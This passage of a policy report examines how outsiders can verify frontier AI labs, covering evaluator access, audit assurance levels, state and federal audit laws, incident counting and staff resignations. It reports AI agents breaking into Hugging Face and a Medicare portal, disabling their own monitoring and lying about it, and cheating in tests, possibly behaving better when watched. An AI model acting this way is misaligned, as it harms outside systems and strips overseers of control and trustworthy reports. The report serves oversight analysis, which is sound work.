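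Government testers have used this access well. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that the American center had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, they could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But a lab can end its agreement with the testers, which makes the agreement a weaker basis for reporting bad news than a law, and neither institute has to publish everything it finds. Both institutes also focus mostly on models, and much less on how managers decide whether to release them.

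Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. If the documents aren't enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its software interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

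The AI Act's provisions on the AI Office's evaluations cover access to models and don't mention visits to a lab's offices. They don't require the AI Office to publish its evaluations, and the office must protect trade secrets. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

Private evaluators enter AI labs by invitation. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they behave, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's published account, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR has since published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report, so an invited evaluator can still criticize a lab. But Brundage and colleagues observe that labs usually grant this access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that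 labs can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents after their 2026 break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access free, and the model METR used came from the same family as the one involved in the attack. That doesn't mean METR went easy on OpenAI, but few evaluators could do similar work if a lab refused to help.

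| Who gets in | Basis | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and British government institutes | Agreement with each lab | Models before and after release | Selected results |
| EU AI Office | Law | Documents, models and source code | No duty to publish evaluations |
| METR and other private evaluators | Invitation | Whatever the contract allows | Often subject to the lab's review |

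### How much an audit can prove

Two auditors may both say that a lab is following its safety framework, one after reading a few documents and the other after interviewing staff and searching internal logs. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to help readers tell such audits apart.

Level 1 matches the best current practice. The auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Such an audit could find that a new chatbot's safeguards were easy to defeat, but it would probably miss a dangerous model that the lab used only internally.

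At Level 2, the auditor gets more non-public information, takes less on trust, and looks at the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. This auditor might discover that managers had shortened a round of tests to meet a launch date. The paper recommends Level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading labs.

A Level 3 auditor would check things that a Level 2 auditor has to assume. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at either level, partly because the technical methods don't exist.

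An audit finding about an AI system can also become misleading within days or weeks, as the lab changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring in between. They also want each conclusion to lapse once its assumptions stop being true.

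The proposed access includes training processes, staff interviews and records of how a lab divides its computing power. An auditor could have used those records to check whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge of computing power to its safety researchers.

The levels also help explain the older failures. The FAA had the legal power to see almost anything at Boeing, but it depended on Boeing's employees to tell it what mattered. A law that lets auditors see everything won't achieve much if they only have the time and staff for a Level 1 audit.

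### Government inspectors or private ones

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine existing audit regimes, most of them American, to see whether governments should do this work themselves. The regimes included the certification of airliners, medical software and radio devices, the auditing of listed companies' accounts, and cybersecurity checks at nuclear plants.

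For each industry, the researchers asked who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it. Public bodies tended to do more where the information was sensitive, the companies' claims were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain, and an accident could badly hurt people outside the company. They also did more in industries with only a few large firms. Aviation regulators were heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, while the government supervised them.

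Advanced AI resembles aviation on most of these points. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies carry out the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private firms could audit management and security and test models from the outside, as an ordinary user would. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU might need hundreds of public employees for this, though they acknowledge the figure is rough.

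The study describes how governments have divided the work but doesn't assess which division prevents the most accidents. Boeing's case is a reason not to read too much into it, because a government can be closely involved on paper and still see only what the company chooses to show it. Aviation counts as a regime with heavy public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees supplied much of the evidence on the 737 MAX.

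### Audits that the law requires, and audits that it doesn't

Illinois is the only American state that requires outside audits of AI labs. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), explains the requirement. From January 2028, a developer above the same computing and revenue thresholds as in California's SB 53 must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the findings, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

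The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the first chamber, would give auditors all the materials they reasonably needed, but the lab could restrict note-taking and make them read documents on its premises. The lab would choose the redactions, and would describe and justify each one where it could do so safely. State freedom-of-information law would not cover the full audit or reports of critical safety incidents.

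An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. Power's objection applies here, since a lab with a weak framework could still get a good audit. But the audit would be useful to outsiders, who can read a published framework and judge its promises but can't currently tell whether the lab keeps them.

Lawyers may also limit what auditors write down. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep documents out of court. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before audits become mandatory. That could help a lab fix problems early, but the law would not require the lab to publish the results.

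California has not required such an audit so far. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators cut an audit requirement from SB 53 to satisfy opponents. The requirement would have started in 2030. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom signed two bills about auditors on 9 September 2026.

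The first, SB 813, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving independent verification organisations. No developer has to hire one, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Approved verifiers must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish what they find at a particular lab. The 2025 version was much more generous to companies and included immunity from civil claims over harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

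The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can sell audits of whether an AI system complies with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, but an auditor's findings go to the company that hired it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators also weakened the limits on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking such jobs for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

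OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The recommendations that California Governor Gavin Newsom announced on 18 November 2026 would go much further than the two laws. They include independent testing, shutdown orders, a requirement for verified plans to contain a dangerous model, and a state power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, but only legislation could make labs submit to the new checks.

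### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system and override state laws on auditing. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Congress has been slow to act on AI. None of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

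The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes the bill's two main tiers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier. OpenAI would be well inside the upper tier, according to its leaked accounts. Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue in July, would fall outside both.

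The annual auditor would check whether the lab had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. The licensed verifier would judge whether the lab's precautions were good enough, and could see the lab's records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend work on the model.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would give annual auditors access to a lab's staff and systems as well as its documents, which is broader than the wording in the Illinois bill. The lab would have to publish a redacted audit within 30 days, and could again restrict note-taking. OpenAI backs the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but the company's own plan would leave more of the safety standard to labs and auditors.

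| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Outside check of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | Optional, by state-approved verifiers |
| California AB 1405 | Law | None required; auditors must register from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest labs |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | Independent testing from training to deployment |

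The federal bill would extend audits to labs across the country, perhaps before 2028 if Congress moved quickly. But it would also stop California from adopting the stricter checks the state proposed in November.

### If the lab pays the auditor

Under all of these laws and the federal bill, a lab can pay the organisation that checks it. The Illinois text, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act all ban fees that depend on the result. This prevents the most obvious form of bribery, but it doesn't stop labs from shopping for lenient auditors, as Weil expects them to.

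There is good experimental evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers left about half of 473 factories under the normal system, in which each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had some of the measurements repeated, and later paid auditors for accuracy.

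Under the normal system, auditors reported a suspicious number of factories just below the legal limit, while the repeat measurements found many above it. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then polluted less, which suggests that honest audits changed their behaviour.

So Weil is right about the danger, but the experiment also suggests that private auditing can work. The auditors in both groups came from the same pool of private firms. The researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Because they made these changes together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

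The last part would be hard to copy in AI. Two honest teams looking for deceptive behaviour in the same model may disagree, whereas competent technicians measuring smoke from the same chimney should get similar answers. A regulator would therefore struggle to tell whether an auditor who missed a problem had been lenient or had missed it by chance.

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The board found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023. It picks riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better, but the figure is still alarming for an industry with a century of practice. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

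Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act still lacks truly independent verification, and that oversight begins too late unless labs keep records as events happen. Under the bill, the government would license verifiers and Congress's auditors would study their independence every year, but a lab could still choose the most agreeable licensed verifier.

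The simplest remedy would be for a public body to assign auditors and pay them from fees charged to all the labs. California is due to have a list of auditors by January 2029, and Illinois will be able to charge large developers for the cost of running its law from January 2027, when the law takes effect. Both states still leave the choice of auditor to the lab.

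## Incident counts: whether they warn of disasters

Companies have to record many of their injuries, leaks and equipment failures, so outsiders can use the totals to follow a company between inspections and audits. The totals are useful as warnings only if the incidents have something in common with the disaster people fear.

### BP's record year for injuries

Suppose a refinery's staff work 4 million hours in a year and suffer 30 recordable injuries. By the standard American formula, its injury rate is 30 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 1.5 injuries per 200,000 hours worked.

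If an explosion also killed 15 people, the official American rate would stay at 1.5, because it leaves out deaths. BP's own version would rise to 2.25. It included deaths but gave each one the same weight as any other recordable injury, according to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

In July 2004, managers at the Texas City refinery told BP's head of refining that their injury rate was the "best ever". A pipe had burst that March and started a fire that did $30 million in damage, and a contractor had died in a fall in May. In September, hot water and steam fatally burned two more workers, but BP still raised the site's bonuses. One of its safety executives said that senior managers had considered intervening at Texas City but didn't because the injury rate was improving.

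The explosion at the refinery happened on 23 March 2005. The refinery's safety plan of 15 March had warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

BP then appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety. Explosions are rare and add almost nothing to a refinery's injury figures in a normal year, so a low injury rate mostly means the company is good at preventing falls, cuts and car accidents.

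BP had better figures but made little use of them. It counted losses of containment, in which oil, gas or chemicals escape from the equipment meant to hold them. At its Texas City refinery, the count rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The share of process-safety tasks the refinery completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Its process-safety manager said this figure had fallen since BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses.

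The rise in leaks could partly reflect better reporting, because BP's earlier records were incomplete. Before 2005, the stack that caused the disaster had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. CSB investigators could not find three of them in any BP database, and BP had investigated only two as safety incidents. But the refinery's equipment was also out of service unusually often, placing it 79th of 82 American refineries on that measure. This and the fire in March 2004 make a real decline in safety the more likely explanation.

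Outsiders got these figures from the investigations, two years too late. Even then, the Baker panel couldn't tell from the totals which of two BP refineries was further behind on pipe inspections. At the end of 2005, Toledo had 1,803 overdue inspections and Carson had 362, but Toledo counted individual points on its pipes, while Carson counted whole piping systems, each with many such points.

Five years after the explosion, oil industry trade associations were still citing low injury rates as evidence that refineries had become safer, according to Johnson's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*.

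### Counting fires and leaks

In 2007, the CSB asked the steelworkers' union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association, to develop a better set of measures. API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in 2010, sorts the measures into four tiers.

Tier 1 covers the worst releases, including any that kills a worker, puts a member of the public in hospital, leads officials to order an evacuation, or causes more than $100,000 of fire damage. Tier 2 covers smaller events, such as a fire that does more than $2,500 of damage, according to slides by the API. The rate Keim described in testimony for the API uses the same formula as the injury rate, so a refinery with two events in 4 million hours would score 0.1.

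Tiers 3 and 4 are closer to warnings. Tier 3 counts events that tested a safety system without causing a serious release, and Tier 4 tracks whether staff are keeping up with work such as inspections and training. The API intends both for internal use at each site, so the public mostly learns about things that have already gone wrong.

BP's sustainability report for 2025, published in March 2026, gives five years of figures:

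| BP process safety events | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16 | 46 | 62 |
| 2022 | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| 2023 | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| 2024 | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| 2025 | 5 | 22 | 27 |

BP's total incident count fell by 29% in 2025, but the number of the most serious events rose from three to five. With numbers this small, the rise could easily be chance. BP's annual report described the result as strong, and its bonus formula uses the total (BP). Managers therefore get as much credit for preventing a $3,000 fire as for preventing a fatal one.

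The five-year decline in BP's incident count is more convincing than any single year's change. But in 2022, when the count fell by 12, a September fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, which BP then operated.

Incident counts also depend on what a company excludes. BP leaves several recently acquired businesses out of its safety statistics while it merges their reporting systems with its own. One of them is TravelCenters of America, a truck-stop chain where three employees died at work in 2025. BP describes the deaths in its report but doesn't count them in its injury rate, which it says fell by 21%.

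Definitions can also change. The API raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000 in its latest edition, according to the trade magazine Chemical Processing. A $50,000 fire that once counted as Tier 1 is now Tier 2, so a company could report fewer Tier 1 events without having fewer fires.

These figures are still a big improvement on what the public had before 2005, when the CSB found that public reporting on process safety was "extremely weak or non-existent". But the industry largely wrote the standard itself. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the CSB accepted the result but regretted that no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders had joined the drafting committee. AI labs that drew up their own incident categories would be just as free to choose convenient thresholds.

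### Near misses on aircraft and power lines

Outsiders can see much more in aviation. The NTSB publishes its accident investigations in a searchable database, and airlines report their flights and hours to the government, so anyone can calculate an accident rate. NASA also puts many of the confidential reports it receives from pilots online, with the names removed.

Some of those reports concerned the 737 MAX. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, two American pilots described their planes pitching nose-down soon after take-off. Another pilot called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". *The Dallas Morning News* found at least five complaints about the MAX in NASA's database and reported them on 12 March 2019, two days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

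An outsider who had found the reports earlier would have had reason to worry, but might have misunderstood the problem. The two planes had pitched down with the autopilot on, whereas the software that caused the crashes ran only with it off. The complaint about the manual was closer to the real problem, since Boeing had left the software out of the manual. NASA warns against using its database to judge how common a problem is, because pilots choose whether to report.

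A much clearer near miss happened the day before the Lion Air crash, when the same aircraft developed the same fault on a flight from Bali to Jakarta. The crew regained control with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, but their written report left out some of the most important symptoms. Engineers cleared the plane to fly, and a different crew flew it the next morning.

The FAA was able to estimate, after only that one crash, that there would be about 15 more. Its analysts combined the chance of a sensor failing with the expected amount of flying and the chance of a crew reacting wrongly, which they assumed was 1 in 100. The estimate works out to one fatal crash every two or three years. It was the best warning anyone had before the second crash, but the public didn't see it until a year after the FAA made it.

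Near-miss data can also reveal the specific danger behind the next disaster. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then examined the airport's 944,179 commercial flights between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 cases, or about one in every 11,000 flights, a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had the data but had not acted on the pattern.

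California has required PG&E to record fires started by its equipment since 2014. *The Wall Street Journal* counted more than 1,500 by the end of 2017, or more than one a day. Most were small, but they started the same way the Camp Fire did, so the count was relevant to that danger in a way that the injury rate at Texas City was not to the risk of an explosion. The newspaper published its count in January 2019, two months after the Camp Fire.

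In these cases, the near misses held useful information, but someone had to look for the pattern in time. A public database makes that more likely because it lets journalists and researchers look too.

### How little a clean record proves

A company with no disasters may be safe, or it may not have operated for long enough to have one. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), two medical statisticians, gave a simple way to check in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

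If each trial has the same small chance, p, of ending in disaster, the chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Statisticians call it the 95% upper bound, and for small p it is about 3 divided by n.

If BP's five American refineries had all gone five years without a major explosion, that would have been 25 refinery-years with none. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk would still have been about 3/25, or 12% a year at each refinery. The true risk might have been far lower, but 25 refinery-years would have been too few to show that.

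A new type of airliner that completes 200,000 flights without a fatal crash could still have a rate as high as 15 fatal crashes per million flights, at 95% confidence. Modern airliners average well under one per million. The 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, and those months gave little evidence about a fault that caused crashes so rarely.

For AI, imagine five labs that each operate for four years without a catastrophe. That gives 20 lab-years and an upper bound of 15% per lab per year. But the rule assumes that the risk stays constant, and the labs keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If only the most recent year is comparable with the next, there are just five lab-years to go on, and the bound rises to about 45%. (Three divided by five would be 60%, but the shortcut is inaccurate for such small numbers.)

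These figures, which should not be read as forecasts, show why it would be a mistake to take comfort from the absence of an AI catastrophe so far, and why smaller incidents matter so much in estimating the risk.

### What the state laws make labs report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which fall into four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
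2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes reality and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt, the theft would not be reportable under the first category. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was not reportable either, because it injured nobody and didn't meet the conditions of the fourth category.

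An oil company under similar rules would report explosions but almost none of the leaks that came before them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, partly by narrowing the list of reportable incidents.

The fourth category is the only one that covers near misses, and the developer has to make a difficult judgement before reporting one. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. This looks like the kind of event the fourth category is for,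 but it was reportable only if it demonstrated a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe, and a lab has an interest in deciding that it didn't.

A developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers and members of the public report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The largest developers also use the portal to send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

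SB 53 exempts these submissions from California's public-records law, so outsiders can't read them. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. A reader might learn that there were three incidents in a year, but not whether one lab had all three. That is a serious limitation, especially because only a handful of labs build the most capable models.

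New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, uses similar categories and shortens the main deadline to 72 hours. Illinois also requires confidential reports of critical safety incidents.

Some of this secrecy may be justified. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a computer could help someone repeat the attack, and companies may report more frankly if their reports stay confidential. NASA's programme depends on confidentiality, but NASA still publishes descriptions of what happened, with the names removed, so that other pilots can learn from them. California could similarly publish a short description of each incident, after a delay long enough to fix the weakness.

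If California's first summary contains no incidents, that would be little reassurance, because the categories are so narrow that a lab could have a very bad year for safety and report nothing. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers want the state to collect more, but they point out that it must also decide how officials will prioritize the reports.

### Europe's duty and a volunteer database

The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly. They include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must track such incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

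A voluntary code of practice turns that phrase into deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign the code.

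The European rule could therefore cover a damaging cyberattack in which nobody was hurt. The public might not see the report, though, because the Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish it.

Volunteers have tried to fill the gap with the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020 and is modeled on aviation's accident databases. Its editors collect reports, mostly from the press, of harm and near harm from AI, and group those about the same event as one incident. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Anyone can search it, and labs cannot remove entries.

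But the database depends on what journalists notice. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 of its incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI use and the number of reporters covering it also grew rapidly that year, so the increase can't show that AI became more dangerous to use. A fake video of a celebrity is also more likely to make the news than a model disabling its monitoring inside a lab. The database's individual cases are more useful than its totals for judging a particular lab.

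### OpenAI's 19 cases and Gray Swan's tests

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June, but an outsider who plotted them by publication date would see trouble growing in the autumn.

The cases are useful because they describe what went wrong, and the press would have struggled to discover many of them. But OpenAI's list doesn't give the total number of tasks the cases came from. The rate would be about one case in 5,000 if there were 100,000 long tasks, or about one in 5 million if there were 100 million. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, so the true number may be higher.

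Disclosure of a breach can take months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government didn't find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

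A stricter deadline in California's SB 53 would have made no difference, because the breach injured nobody and so didn't fall into the law's first three categories. The law also doesn't require a lab to notify the owner of a system that its model has entered. For the owner, that notice may be the most urgent report, because they need to fix the vulnerability and find out what the agent saw.

The security startup Gray Swan publishes figures that do have a denominator. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in early December, reports how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios.

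| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Because Gray Swan runs the tests itself, a lab can't improve its score by keeping quiet. The tests also give each model the same opportunities to cheat, which no collection of real incidents can do. The gap between Google's two models shows that one model's score may not represent the whole company.

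The scores are less useful for estimating how often agents misbehave in real work. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to give agents a chance to cheat, and ordinary tasks may offer fewer temptations or different ones. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases of cheating if customers gave GPT-6.2 Astra a million tasks as tempting as the tests. Cheating on a task is also different from breaking into a health insurer, so a model could do well on a test of one and badly on a test of the other.

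| Record | Who selects the incidents | Denominator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| State incident reports | Mostly the lab, within legal categories | No | Anonymous annual summary in California |
| EU serious-incident reports | The lab, within legal categories | No | No duty to publish |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteer editors, mostly from news reports | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's published cases | OpenAI | No | Yes |
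| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan, from its own tests | Test runs | Yes |

### More danger or more candour

OpenAI has published a long list of misbehaviour, yet its latest model has the lowest cheating rate of the five in the table. Most of the 19 cases on the list happened months before the tests, probably with earlier models. OpenAI may also have looked harder for problems than its competitors, or been more willing to publish them.

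Hospitals have the same difficulty. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Amy Edmondson, 1996) found that, among eight hospital units, those with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. The study is too small to settle how common this is, but it is a good reason not to rank organisations by the number of problems they admit.

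In aviation, too, reports increased as flying became much safer. NASA's programme received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives around 100,000 a year. American AI labs have no equivalent of the protection from penalties that encourages pilots to report, so the most candid lab may attract the most criticism.

If a lab's incident count rises only because staff are reporting more, minor incidents should increase faster than serious ones, which are harder to hide. A similar rise in both is more worrying. Outsiders can also look at who found the incidents. Monitoring is probably working if the lab finds most problems itself within days, but not if the lab keeps hearing about them from victims.

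A common standard would make those comparisons easier, and the oil industry's tiers could be a starting point. Tier 1 might include any time an agent entered an outside system without permission, even if no one was hurt. Tier 2 might include incidents in which an agent escaped its restrictions or weakened monitoring inside the lab. Each lab would divide its totals by the hours its agents worked, which it could estimate from the usage records it already keeps to manage its computers and bill customers.

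Suppose a lab reports four Tier 1 incidents in 20 million agent-hours one year, and six in 60 million the next. Its rate has halved, from 0.2 to 0.1 per million hours, which suggests the lab has become more careful or its models better behaved. But two more outside organisations suffered break-ins than the year before, so the public needs to see the count as well as the rate.

Both figures would still leave out anything the lab failed to notice. A lab could estimate how much it misses by staging harmless break-ins and counting how many its monitoring team catches. If the team caught 60 out of 100, the six incidents it reported might have been ten. The estimate would be rough, since real misconduct may be harder to spot than the staged kind, but it would give outsiders some idea of how far to trust a low number.

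## Resignations and staff statements: how much they tell

An incident count leaves out problems that haven't caused an incident yet, such as a safety team that is short of computing power or that managers keep overruling. Employees often know about these problems long before outsiders, who tend to find out when somebody quits.

People watch departures from AI labs partly because few researchers know how to test and control the most capable models, and journalists and competitors know many of them by name. These researchers can easily find other work, so they can resign over a disagreement, and many explain their reasons on social media within days.

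Insiders at Boeing also raised warnings, but more quietly. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. He retired that August, two months before the Lion Air crash, but the public didn't learn of his warnings until December 2019. In 2018, an outsider could have seen only that a manager had retired. Pierson's concern was factory quality, whereas investigators mainly blamed the crashes on software design.

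### What the leavers and signatories said

On 14 May 2024, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team announced that they were leaving. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, made no complaint and said he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Jan Leike gave his reasons three days later, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

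Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had left a month earlier because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its models became more powerful.

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of Anthropic's safeguards research team. His public letter warned that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular failure. The company thanked him and pointed out that he hadn't been its head of safety.

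The largest staff statement came on 28 July 2026, a week after news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later more than 1,300.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the letter asks for the ability to slow AI down later. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) and the San Francisco news site Mission Local both inaccurately described it as a call to slow AI down. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit, so a signature is poor evidence that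 somebody disagrees with their employer. The letter is more useful as an admission by people at rival companies that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

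According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon considered the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

*I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that Anthropic answered that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards and that OpenAI declined to comment. Five days after the resignation, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He had just published an essay, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* presented it as a call for a slowdown, although he wrote in it that pacing didn't mean halting training.

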